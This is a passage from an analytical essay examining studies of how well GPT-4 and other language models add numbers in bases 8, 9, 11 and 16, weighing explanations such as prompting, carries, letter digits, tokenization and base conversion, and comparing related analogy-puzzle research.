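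With 16 examples, the gap disappeared in base 8 and shrank to between 11 and 13 points in the other three bases. Without examples, the base-9 gap under step-by-step prompting had been almost 60 points, so most of it depended on how the researchers posed the question.

A single example raised GPT-4's score by 37 points in base 8 and by almost 10 in base 9, but lowered it by 31 points in base 11 and 25 in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that the letter digits in bases 11 and 16 may explain the difference.

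The example may also have changed GPT-4's method. It shows column addition and states that 5 + 8 is 12 without explaining why. A model that copies this format has to recall the digit sums of the base. If GPT-4 had been converting to base 10 before, the example would have moved it to a shorter method that relied on sums it recalled poorly. This would explain why a correct and relevant example could make the answers worse, though nobody has tested the explanation on these answers.

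The solutions in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* avoid this difficulty by adding each column in base 10 and then converting the total. A model can follow this pattern without knowing the digit sums of the other base.

### Did the examples teach GPT-4 to add?

GPT-4's scores may have improved because the examples led it to use a method it already had, in which case its low scores without examples underestimate its ability. Or the examples may have supplied the method or some of the digit sums, which it lacked. Both seem to have happened, to different degrees in different bases.

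After seeing one two-digit example in base 8, GPT-4 solved 97.3% of the problems. The example contains only two digit sums and the carry, so GPT-4 must already have known the other digit sums or been able to work them out. The score is 15 points higher than its direct score, so GPT-4 could solve many base-8 sums that it got wrong when answering directly. The 38-point gap with written steps was therefore mostly due to GPT-4 failing to use column addition.

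In base 9, the scores rise more slowly, as they would if each example added a few missing facts. Sixteen examples contain 32 columns, and only 20 digit sums in base 9 differ from those in base 10. If the examples were chosen at random, they would include a little over half of those 20 sums. The examples may therefore have given GPT-4 a good part of the base-9 addition table along with the method.

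This can't fully explain the base 16 result. Sixteen examples can show at most 32 of the 106 new digit sums, yet GPT-4 solved 88.7% of the problems. If mistakes in the two columns are independent, it got about 94% of the columns right. GPT-4 must have recalled or worked out most of the digit sums itself.

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* tests the missing-facts explanation more directly. The researchers examined GPT-4's answers to base-16 sums when the prompt included five worked examples, and found that 81% of its errors came from wrong rules, meaning reusable steps such as digit sums. They then had GPT-4 solve practice problems and collected the rules that appeared often enough in correct solutions. In a further test, they put this list in the prompt along with the five examples.

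| Two-digit sums, GPT-4 (June 2023) | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 30.6 | 22.2 | 72.2 |
| Five examples | 75.0 | 52.8 | 83.3 |
| Five examples and the list of rules | 86.1 | 88.9 | 100.0 |

The percentages correspond to only 36 problems per base, so small differences mean little, but in base 11 the number of correct answers rose from 19 to 32. Over all three bases and numbers of two to four digits, GPT-4 averaged 78.4% with the correct list of rules, 57.4% with no list, and 23.7% with a list whose answers had been replaced with random ones. Much of what GPT-4 still lacked in base 11 after five examples was therefore knowledge of the digit sums.

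GPT-3.5's results in the same study link this to how common the base is. Five examples raised its score on two-digit sums from 30.6% to 83.3% in base 16, but in base 11 it stayed at 5.6%. The examples had the same format in both bases, and five of them contain at most ten digit sums, a tiny part of the base-16 addition table. GPT-3.5 had probably learned much of that table in training, but little of the base-11 table. This is good evidence that part of the advantage of a common base comes from familiar digit sums.

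Even with the list of rules that GPT-4 had produced, GPT-3.5 got most of the two-digit sums wrong. It solved 13.9% in base 11 and 25.0% in base 9, and its base 9 score was no better than without a list. The researchers say that it tended to fall back on its own rules, which were mostly those of base 10. Evidently, a model needs some ability to set base 10 aside before a list of rules for another base helps it much.

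Examples that show only answers may help much less. Ye and colleagues gave 32 solved base-8 sums, without any working, to Gemma-2 9B, a much smaller model from 2024. The model correctly answered 93 of 100 new sums that had no carry out of the units column, for which the base-10 answer was also right. When there was a carry, it correctly answered only 16 of 100 sums of one kind and 14 of 100 of another, and it usually gave the unchanged base-10 answer. The experiment does not show whether Gemma lacked the method that GPT-4 had or needed to see the steps.

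### Would more examples close the gap?

Wu and colleagues write that the gap remains "substantial" in bases 9, 11 and 16. Because the improvement levels off towards 16 examples, they think more would be unlikely to eliminate it. They concede that no one can rule out a better prompt, but they doubt that any prompt would close the gap completely.

Their figures support this better for base 9 than for bases 11 and 16. As the number of examples rose from 8 to 16, GPT-4's errors per 1,000 sums fell by about a fifth in base 9 (from 142 to 116) and by about a third in base 11 (from 204 to 131) and base 16 (from 165 to 113). A score has to rise more slowly as it approaches 100%, so smaller gains alone do not show that it has reached a limit. The researchers stopped at 16 examples, when the scores in bases 11 and 16 were still improving.

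The list of rules closed the gap in base 16, at least on 36 problems, but GPT-4 still missed five sums in base 9 and four in base 11. With five examples, the same version of GPT-4 scored 99.1% in base 10. The prediction that some gap would remain with better prompts held in two of the three bases, but the remaining gap was far smaller than the original.

An older experiment used far more than 16 examples, but it used them to train the model instead of putting them in a prompt. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), the researchers trained a language model on 1,000 addition problems in each of several bases and then tested it on 15-digit sums. It learned bases 2, 3 and 10 without difficulty and did slightly worse in base 19. The researchers assumed that bases 3 and 19 are both rare in ordinary text. If so, rarity alone would not explain why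 the model did worse only in base 19. The number of single-digit sums might explain it, since base 3 has 9 and base 19 has 361.

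## Whether sums in other bases are harder in themselves

Wu and colleagues chose bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 partly to keep the sums about as hard as in base 10. They concede that someone could argue that base 11 is harder because it has one more digit to deal with, or that base 9 is harder because its sums are longer on average. The first argument implies that base 9 should be easier than base 10, and the second implies that base 11 should be, but GPT-4 did far worse in both than in base 10.

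### Digit sums, carries and the length of answers

Counting pairs of digits shows how much work column addition takes in each base. The first three columns of figures below come from such counts, not from published results, and assume that every two-digit number in the base is equally likely. The last column repeats GPT-4's scores with the direct prompt.

| Base | Single-digit sums | Units column carries | Answer has three digits | GPT-4's score |
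|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 43.8% | 62.5% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 81 | 44.4% | 61.1% | 23.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 121 | 45.5% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| 16 | 256 | 46.9% | 56.3% | 63.0% |

A base with b digits has b² ordered pairs of digits to add. If one units digit is a, then a of the b possible partners bring the total to b or more. Summing over all values of a gives b(b − 1)/2 pairs that carry, so the chance of a carry is (b − 1)/(2b). The next column carries if its digits add up to at least b, or if they add up to b − 1 and the units column carries. For two-digit numbers with nonzero first digits, the chance of this, and so of a three-digit answer, is (b + 2)/(2b).

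The order of GPT-4's scores across the bases doesn't match any of these measures. GPT-4 scored almost 40 points higher in base 16 than in base 9, although base 16 has more than three times as many digit sums. The chance of a carry hardly changes from base to base. Answers are longer in base 9, as Wu and colleagues say, but only about 11 more answers per 1,000 sums have three digits.

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* also gives a reason to doubt that the number of digit sums matters much by itself. Its method, in which GPT-4 collects rules from practice problems, needed about 500 problems to produce a clear gain in base 11 but only 100 in base 16, which has twice as many digit sums.

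Some carries may be harder than others, especially when a model answers without written steps. A model writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined this in base-10 sums with three-digit answers, using the small models Gemma and Mistral. While each model was producing the leading digit, the researchers could read that digit from its internal states with high accuracy, but their accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24%. They concluded that both models ignore the effect of the units column on the leading digit.

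That effect matters in sums such as 27 + 62 in base 9, where the second column carries only because the first does. But by the same kind of counting, such sums make up 4.9% of all two-digit sums in base 9 and 4.4% in base 10, so they are too rare to explain much of the gap.

Models also make mistakes when a column's total is at or just below the point of carrying. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave base-10 sums of up to 100 digits to several models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In many of the errors, the model carried when a column totalled nine or failed to carry when it totalled ten. The equivalent totals in base b are b − 1 and b, and the chance that a units column has one of them is (2b − 1)/b². This is 23% in base 8, 21% in base 9, 19% in base 10, 17% in base 11 and 12% in base 16. If these borderline columns were the main difficulty,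 GPT-4 should have done worst in base 8, but that was its best base after base 10.

### Effects of the filter

The filter kept only sums whose answers differ from their base-10 answers, and it changed the mix of problems more than the choice of base did. Wu and colleagues say only that they sampled the sums at random, so the next table assumes that they drew from all two-digit numbers in each base and kept any sum containing a letter. The table's figures are again calculated.

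| Test set | No carry | Average carries per sum | Answer has three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 8, filtered | 0% | 1.40 | 82% |
| Base 9, filtered | 0% | 1.39 | 81% |
| Base 10, unfiltered | 24% | 1.05 | 60% |
| Base 11, filtered | 10% | 1.25 | 71% |
| Base 16, filtered | 22% | 1.07 | 58% |

The 24% for base 10 is the probability that neither column produces a carry. The units digits produce no carry in 55 of 100 cases, and the tens digits, which cannot be 0, produce none of their own in 36 of 81. Multiplying the two gives 0.55 × 36/81, or about 0.24.

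The base-9 sums were harder than the base-10 sums, with longer answers and a third more carries. But this can't explain GPT-4's gap. With the direct prompt, it got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, and about 756 of those should have had at least one carry, so removing the sums without carries would have left its score at 100%. The same is roughly true of the other models. Even if all 13 of PaLM-2's base-10 errors came from sums with carries, it solved about 98% of those sums. The filter could matter more for PaLM-2 with written steps, where it made 178 errors in base 10. If they all involved carries, its score on a filtered set would have been about 76% instead of 82%.

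The filter doesn't explain the differences among the other bases either. The sets for bases 8 and 9 are almost identical in their carries and answer lengths, but GPT-4's direct scores on them differ by 59 points. The base-16 set is nearly the same as the base-10 set in both respects, yet GPT-4 scored 37 points lower on it.

*Tokenization counts* (2024) grouped base-10 addition problems by how many carries they need and found no clear trend in accuracy, which supports the view that the number of carries matters little.

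### Letter digits

Letters occur only in bases 11 and 16, so they can't have lowered the scores in bases 8 and 9. If the numbers come from the whole range, about 96% of two-digit sums in base 16 contain a letter in the question or the answer, compared with 46% in base 11. The filter raises these shares to 99% and 54%.

There is some evidence that unfamiliar symbols make arithmetic harder for models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for BERT, an older kind of language model. People can make mistakes with letters too. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* gives 5 + A = E as an example of a base-16 rule, but A stands for ten, so the sum is fifteen, which is F.

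Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, gave models number puzzles in fifteen bases, from 4 to 19 without 10. In one version, the letters A, B, C and D stood for unknown digits, and in the other, random pieces of text did. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles with random text but failed two of those with letters, in bases 12 and 16. A and B conventionally mean ten and eleven in those bases, which may have confused the model. The two failures may also be accidental, since GPT-4 solved the lettered puzzles in bases 13, 14 and 15, where the same confusion could arise. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, solved every puzzle in both versions.

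Letters cannot be the main difficulty in the addition test, because GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11 and did worst in base 9, which has no letters. They also can't explain the whole base-11 gap. If GPT-4 had failed every base-11 sum with an A and solved all the rest, it would have scored about 46%. It scored 38.4% with the direct prompt, so it must have failed some sums without letters. Wu and colleagues released the models' answers along with their data, so anyone could measure the effect of letters by scoring base-11 sums with and without an A separately.

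### Numbers as tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. Some tokenizers, the programs that split up the text, give every digit its own token. Others have a token for each number up to 999, which makes a long number look like a numeral in base 1000. The choice affects arithmetic even in base 10. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) compared existing models on multiplication and found that those with single-digit tokens did consistently better.

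Models' mistakes often follow token boundaries. *Tokenization counts* describes a class of long sums in which a model always got the first three digits (its first token) right and the fourth wrong. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5, whose tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, they were most often off by three places.

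Two-digit sums are too short for most of these problems. Questions in bases 8 and 9 also use only digits found in base 10, so a tokenizer treats 27 the same way in all three. With letters, the treatment can differ, since a tokenizer that groups only runs of digits would keep 27 whole but split 9F in two. If this made base-16 sums harder, though, the effect was too weak to put accuracy in base 16 below that in base 9 or 11.

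The model's tokens for numbers may also carry decimal information. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could read remainders from these lists for the numbers 0 to 999. A score of about 0 means chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Remainder after dividing by 10 | By 8 | By 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9 | 36.9 | −6.9 |
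| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 32.0 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 29.9 | −2.9 |

The remainder after dividing a decimal number by 10 is its last digit. Column addition in base 9 uses the same digit, since the numeral 27 ends in 7 in either base. Tokens shaped by decimal text therefore don't put column addition at a disadvantage. The final step of the conversion route, however, needs the remainder after dividing by 9, which the classifier couldn't read from the tokens. The tokens do carry a little information about the remainder after dividing by 8, which fits the better scores in base 8. But the classifier examined only the input to these models, and a model can compute a remainder later. Nobody has run the corresponding test on the models that Wu and colleagues used.

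Language models can process numbers digit by digit even when their tokens contain several digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found this in base-10 addition for three such models, two versions of LLaMA 3 and OLMo 2 7B, each of which solved at least 99% of the additions. A model with this kind of tokenizer could therefore use a column method, though the study doesn't show that the method would work in another base.

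### The wording of the prompts

Wu and colleagues' worked examples use decimal names for the columns. The base-11 example carries the 1 to the "tens place" and then adds the "tens digits", although that place is worth eleven. These names affect all four unusual bases and could bias a model toward base 10. But they appear only in the worked examples, so they can't account for the gaps GPT-4 showed without those examples. GPT-4 also reached 99.9% in base 8 despite the decimal names. Nobody has repeated the experiment with neutral names, such as "second column", so the decimal names may have a small effect in the other bases.

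### The extra steps of the conversion route

A stronger objection to the test is that a model may use a longer method outside base 10. Adding two-digit numbers column by column takes two column sums and at most one carry. Converting to base 10 and back takes up to seven operations: a multiplication and an addition to convert each number, one addition in base 10, and two divisions to convert the result back. A solver that converts and makes occasional mistakes will therefore do worse in base 9 even if it understands both bases perfectly.

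The objection applies to all four unusual bases, and there is evidence that GPT-4 did convert when it wrote out its steps without examples. But the number of steps alone is unlikely to have produced the gap. If GPT-4 always converted and was equally likely to go wrong in each of the seven operations, it would have had to get about 13% of them wrong to score 38.6% in base 9. That is a high error rate on calculations such as 2 × 9 for a model that got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10. The divisions are probably harder than the other steps, so the errors may have been concentrated there.

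The number of operations also can't explain the differences between bases. Conversion takes as many steps in base 16 as in base 9, and the numbers are larger, but with written steps GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16. It may have been more practised at converting to and from base 16, in which case its score still depended on how familiar the base was, through familiarity with the conversion.

Wu and colleagues answered this objection for melodies in unusual keys by arguing that relying on the longer method may itself be a sign of overfitting. For addition, that reply is convincing only if the model needs to convert between bases. A model could also convert when it doesn't need to, because explanations of number bases often teach conversion. This seems to be the case in base 8, where a single worked example was enough for GPT-4 to add in columns almost without mistakes. One example helped much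 less in base 9, so the reply is stronger there. But GPT-4 may have lacked the digit sums of base 9, which any solver needs, rather than the general procedure.

### A better-controlled test

A fairer test would use the same written sums in every base. Numerals made of the digits 0 to 7 are valid in bases 8, 9, 10 and 11, so a researcher could change only the stated base. The two numbers being added would then also have the same tokens in every base.

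The number of carries would still differ, since 27 + 62 carries twice in base 9 and not at all in base 10. To prevent this, the researcher could use only columns whose two digits add up to six or less, which never carry in these bases even with a 1 carried from the right, or to eleven or more, which always carry. The answers would then have the same length in every base and contain no letters.

| Sum | Columns that carry | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
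|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 41 | none | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 47 + 25 | units | 74 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| 52 + 63 | second column | 135 | 125 | 115 | 105 |
| 57 + 66 | both | 145 | 134 | 123 | 112 |

These rules allow 950 different sums of two-digit numbers, counting a + b and b + a separately. The 420 sums without carries have the same answer in every base, so they would test whether naming an unusual base disrupts a model's addition even when the base doesn't affect the result. Base 16 does not fit this design because two digits from 0 to 7 add up to at most 14, which is too small to carry in base 16.

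When the carries are matched, every column that carries in base 9 also carries in base 10, so a model could decide when to carry by the base-10 rule and still carry in the right columns. To detect this, the researcher would need a second set of sums with columns that add up to nine, which carry in base 9 but not in base 10. A third set, containing only single-digit sums, would measure how many digit sums the model knows. If it knew 95% of them in base 9 and added perfectly otherwise, it should solve about 90% of two-column sums. A much lower score would point to a problem with carrying or with the procedure as a whole.

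Several published studies contain parts of this design. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* comes closest to testing digit sums separately. It distinguished wrong rules from other errors and supplied the digit sums in the prompt, but it used Wu and colleagues' sums, which include letters as digits and are not matched for carries. Ye and colleagues compared base-8 sums with and without a carry out of the units column, which is close to a separate test of carrying, but they used only one base and a small model. Another approach is to train networks equally in several bases, which removes the difference in familiarity.

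Bhattacharya and colleagues varied only the base, as a matched design requires, but their problems were puzzles rather than column sums. In their sample puzzle, A B is 51, A C is 57, D B is 41, and the solver has to find D C. The answer is 41 + 57 − 51 = 47, and the same calculation works in any base because the place values cancel out. A model could therefore solve puzzles of this form without working out the base.

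## Missing method or faulty execution: longer sums and human performance

Someone who knows column addition can still get a long sum wrong by misreading a digit or forgetting a carry. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. This distinction is associated with Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Wu and colleagues use these terms for people working under unfamiliar rules, but the distinction can be applied to models too. GPT-4 may have failed at base-9 sums because it had no general procedure, or because it had one and made mistakes in applying it.

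A single score can't separate these explanations. For example, two solvers could each score about 56% on unfiltered two-digit addition problems in base 9. One never passes a carry to the next column but makes no other mistakes. About 44% of the sums have a carry out of the units column, so it gets the other 56% right. The other knows the whole method but gets each column wrong a quarter of the time, which gives the same score (0.75 × 0.75).

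Their mistakes would look different. The solver who never carries always answers 80 for 27 + 62 and always gets 23 + 41 right, while the careless solver sometimes gets either one wrong. Their scores would also diverge as the numbers get longer. With four-digit numbers, the solver who never carries would score 17% and the careless one 32%.

### Sums of three- and four-digit numbers

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 longer sums, using step-by-step prompting and no worked examples. These are the percentages of correct answers.

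| Base | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 |

When the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 15 points in base 10 and 65 in base 16. Its accuracy in base 16 went from 35 points above base 9 to more than five points below it, about level with base 11. Base 16 had therefore lost its advantage as a common base, although accuracy was still higher in base 8 than in base 9.

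Wu and colleagues attribute the slow decline in base 10 to memorization. They reason that a model's score should fall as problems get harder if it has to work out the answers, but not by much if it has memorized them.

GPT-4 probably had not memorized whole answers to the longer problems, because there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers in base 10, counting both orders. It could easily have memorized the 100 sums of single digits, but a general procedure needs those too. Accuracy should also decline slowly as sums get longer for any solver that rarely makes mistakes. If a solver gets 96% of columns right, it will solve about 92% of two-digit sums, 88% of three-digit sums and 85% of four-digit sums.

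### Accuracy per column

If a solver gets each column right with probability p, independently of the other columns, it solves a fraction pⁿ of n-column sums, so p is the nth root of its accuracy and can be compared across bases. In base 9, for example, the two-digit score of 0.386 gives p = √0.386, or about 0.62. If four-digit sums differ from two-digit sums only in repeating the same unreliable step more often, p should be the same for both. The values below are calculated from GPT-4's scores and do not appear in Wu and colleagues' paper.

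| Base | p from two digits | p from three digits | p from four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Base 9 fits this model fairly well. A p of 0.62 predicts that GPT-4 would solve about 15% of the four-digit sums, and it solved 14.6%, though its three-digit score is eight points higher than predicted. Base 8 is less regular, because its score hardly changes from two digits to three and then falls by more than half at four.

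The base-10 scores show a small sign of memorization, though not the one that Wu and colleagues point to. The three- and four-digit scores both give a p of about 0.96, which implies a two-digit score of about 91%, but GPT-4 scored 98.2%. Memorizing many of the 8,100 two-digit sums could explain the difference, but GPT-4 may also just have made fewer slips when it had less to write.

Accuracy in bases 11 and 16 falls much further than the model predicts. Based on its two-digit scores, GPT-4 should solve 32% of four-digit sums in base 11 and 55% in base 16, but it solved about 9% in each. Not knowing some digit sums doesn't explain this by itself. A solver that doesn't know C + D in base 16 will fail whenever that pair comes up, but the pair is no more likely to appear in a given column of a long sum than of a short one.

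Longer sums have a larger share of columns that can receive a carry, since the units column is the only one that can't. If these columns are harder, p will fall in every base as the sums get longer, but it did not fall in base 9.

The conversion route explains the scores better. By one count, converting takes seven operations for a two-digit sum, twelve for three digits and seventeen for four. To score as it did in base 9, GPT-4 would have to get about 13% of these operations wrong with two digits, 9% with three and 11% with four. In base 16, the corresponding rates are 4%, 9% and 13%.

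Conversion also involves larger numbers in the larger bases. The largest four-digit number is 4,095 in base 8, 6,560 in base 9, 14,640 in base 11 and 65,535 in base 16. At least the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is known to have habitually converted numbers to decimal. If GPT-4 did so here, the multiplications and divisions were hardest for base 16, which would explain why it lost its early lead in that base. On this explanation, much of the decline comes from mistakes in decimal arithmetic by a model that used a valid but long method.

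These calculations can't establish which method GPT-4 used. The base-9 results fit both column addition and conversion, because both take more steps as the sum gets longer. Errors in different columns are also not independent, since a missed carry affects the next column and a model that overlooks the base can get several columns wrong at once.

The model also doesn't distinguish slips from gaps in knowledge. A solver that knows only some of the digit sums gets a certain share of columns wrong, just as a careless one does. To separate the two causes, one could check whether the wrong columns in GPT-4's answers keep involving the same pairs of digits. Missing digit sums would produce that pattern, while random slips would be spread more evenly across pairs.

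### How people might do

Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is limited, but not necessarily when they have plenty of time to think and correct themselves. In their terms, people have the competence to adapt to new conditions, even if they sometimes need time to turn that competence into reliable performance.

They present this as a hypothesis and report no human scores on the addition problems. They cite research on how people use causal models of the world to imagine alternatives to what happened. That research supports the general idea that people are flexible, but it doesn't show how many four-digit sums an adult would get right in base 9.

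To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to give people the same sums, record how their accuracy changes with time, and note who had already learned about number bases. A programmer who reads hexadecimal every day starts with more competence than someone who has never heard of base 16. If the second person succeeds after ten minutes of teaching, that shows they can learn the method, whereas GPT-4 had to use what it already knew.

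A comparison between people and models would also have to give both the same chance to revise. Wu and colleagues imagine people who can go back over their work, but they scored a single answer from GPT-4 and did not ask it to check. They concede that it is debatable whether their set-up gave the models enough room to work. They add that worked examples could count as extra room, but that a considerable gap remained even with them.

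That reply is only partly convincing, because worked examples don't make a model check its answer. Wu and colleagues also used worked examples only with two-digit sums, so it is unclear how much of the steep decline on longer sums the examples would have prevented.

The argument against the models doesn't depend on how well people do. Wu and colleagues call human behaviour "largely orthogonal" to what they want from language models. If adults also did badly in base 9, that would show only that GPT-4 shared a limitation with them, not that it had a general procedure.

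### Side demands of a task

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem. A child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such extra challenges task demands and argue that they affect language models too. They connect their work to research on making "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, citing Chaz Firestone's 2020 paper on competence and performance.

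Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They measured each ability in two ways. In a set of puzzles with rows of digits, for example, they first had the model write the missing digits. They also compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers. The second method is easier for the model because the right answer only has to be more probable than the others on the list.

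The models generally did better when the task demanded less, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested. The exception was the ability tested with trick questions that had tempting wrong answers. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier in the easier format.

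If the same holds for number bases, comparing models in an unusual base may exaggerate the difference in how well they can add. For example, part of GPT-4's large lead over GPT-3.5 in base 8 could come from GPT-3.5 having more trouble keeping to the stated base while it produced an answer. To reduce how much the model has to produce, a test could offer 100, 89, 90 and 81 as answers to 27 + 62 in base 9 and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. However, a model could choose correctly by working out only the last two digits.

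Hu and Frank's findings may not apply to GPT-4, because all their models had learned only to continue text, without the later training in following instructions that chatbots receive. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a wrong answer from such a model may not be an attempt at a right one. A textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a model that imitates textbooks may do the same. They conclude that findings about these models can't be assumed to hold for models trained to follow instructions.

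It is also unclear what counts as a side demand in base-9 addition. In Hu and Frank's example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the same calculation into a word problem changes the task demands. By this standard, the length of a sum is part of the ability being tested, and the format of the answer is not. Whether the digit sums of base 9 are a side demand depends on the aim of the test. They are if the aim is to find out whether the model has the procedure, but not if it is to find out whether the model can add in base 9.

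### The dispute over letter-string puzzles

Researchers have argued over the same issue in letter puzzles, which they gave to both people and models. The solver sees one string change into another and must change a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people would change i j k l to i j k m.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) then reordered the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all types of the altered puzzles.

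Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people and models more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the new order in the puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell with the altered ones. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%.

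Lewis and Mitchell also borrowed a comprehension check from Wu and colleagues, asking which letter came just after or just before another in the new alphabet. Even when the letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. As with number bases, it could answer a simple question about the changed rule but often failed to use the rule in a larger task.

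People were less robust on harder puzzles. When the puzzle required one more step, such as applying a change in letters to a row of numbers, people solved 36% and GPT-4 solved 27%. On the hardest puzzles, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. The human results therefore support Wu and colleagues' hypothesis only for simple tasks, and only by analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blame the models' failures on counting. They argue that solving a puzzle with an altered alphabet requires counting along a list to find each letter's position in the new order, and language models are known to count poorly. They tested this explanation by giving the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

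One of their puzzles uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t. The string q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so f must become t, two places after f. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the letters' positions, which are 12, 13, 14 and 15 in the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 in the second. It identified the two-place shift in the last letter and applied the same change to k w b f.

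Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. With code, it did about as well as people. When the researchers told the version that could use code not to, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code rather than another difference between the versions. Step-by-step prompting also helped, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

An earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), describes ten puzzles in which GPT-4 had to extend a string by skipping a letter. GPT-4 solved only the one puzzle in which it used code to measure the step. In the other nine, it assumed a step of one.

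Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver needs to know only which letter comes after which, not each letter's position, such as b being the sixth letter. They also object that the code turns an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 changing to 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by putting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to.

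Both sides are right about some of the puzzles. Solving a puzzle with a step of one letter only requires knowing which letter comes next, and GPT-4 passed a test of that. With a step of two, the solver has to measure the step, and Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified steps of up to two letters in either direction only 10.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time, so GPT-4 may also have misunderstood the question.

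Counting can't explain all of the models' failures under changed conditions. Lewis and Mitchell also used puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of digits, normally by filling in the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. This change requires no counting along an alphabet, and GPT-4 located the gap correctly all nine times when they checked. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 still scored 79%, so unfamiliar symbols alone don't explain the drop.

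### Applying the lesson to number bases

Webb and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to tell whether a model lacks a method of addition or has one but gets a step wrong. A researcher can supply the step that seems to cause the failure and see whether the model then succeeds. *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* did this by giving GPT-4 a list of digit sums, which helped most in base 11.

Code would be less useful for this purpose, because a short program can do the whole sum. A correct answer would show that the model understood the problem and could program, but not that it could add in base 9 by itself. In the letter puzzles, GPT-4 still had to find the rule that changed one string into another, even with code. To learn as much about addition, a researcher would have to limit the code to one step, such as looking up digit sums, and leave the carrying to the model.

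Counting also has a different role in addition than in analogy. It is arguably separate from the ability to see an analogy, so a model that fails only at counting may still be good at analogies. But adding in base 9 requires recognizing when a column reaches nine. A model that can't detect this lacks part of the method. If it can identify when to carry but makes mistakes converting numbers to base 10, the fault lies in execution.

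## Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with the same sums, prompts and scoring on reasoning models or on the leading models of 2026. There is therefore no current score to compare directly with GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9. Repeating the experiment would take little work, since Wu and colleagues released their sums.

Several later studies use other bases, but they change the task or score it differently, and the newest models they cover came out in 2025. These studies give good reason to think that some newer models can add in an unusual base, though they don't show how large the gap now is.

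### The 2023 sums in a benchmark of cause and effect

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test, in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*. They built a benchmark from eleven existing datasets, including Wu and colleagues' arithmetic dataset, which has 6,000 items. They tested seven models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

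The benchmark treats the base as a cause and the answer as its effect, with the method of calculation linking the two. In one of the printed examples, changing the base from 10 to 8 changes the answer to 14 + 57 from 71 to 73.

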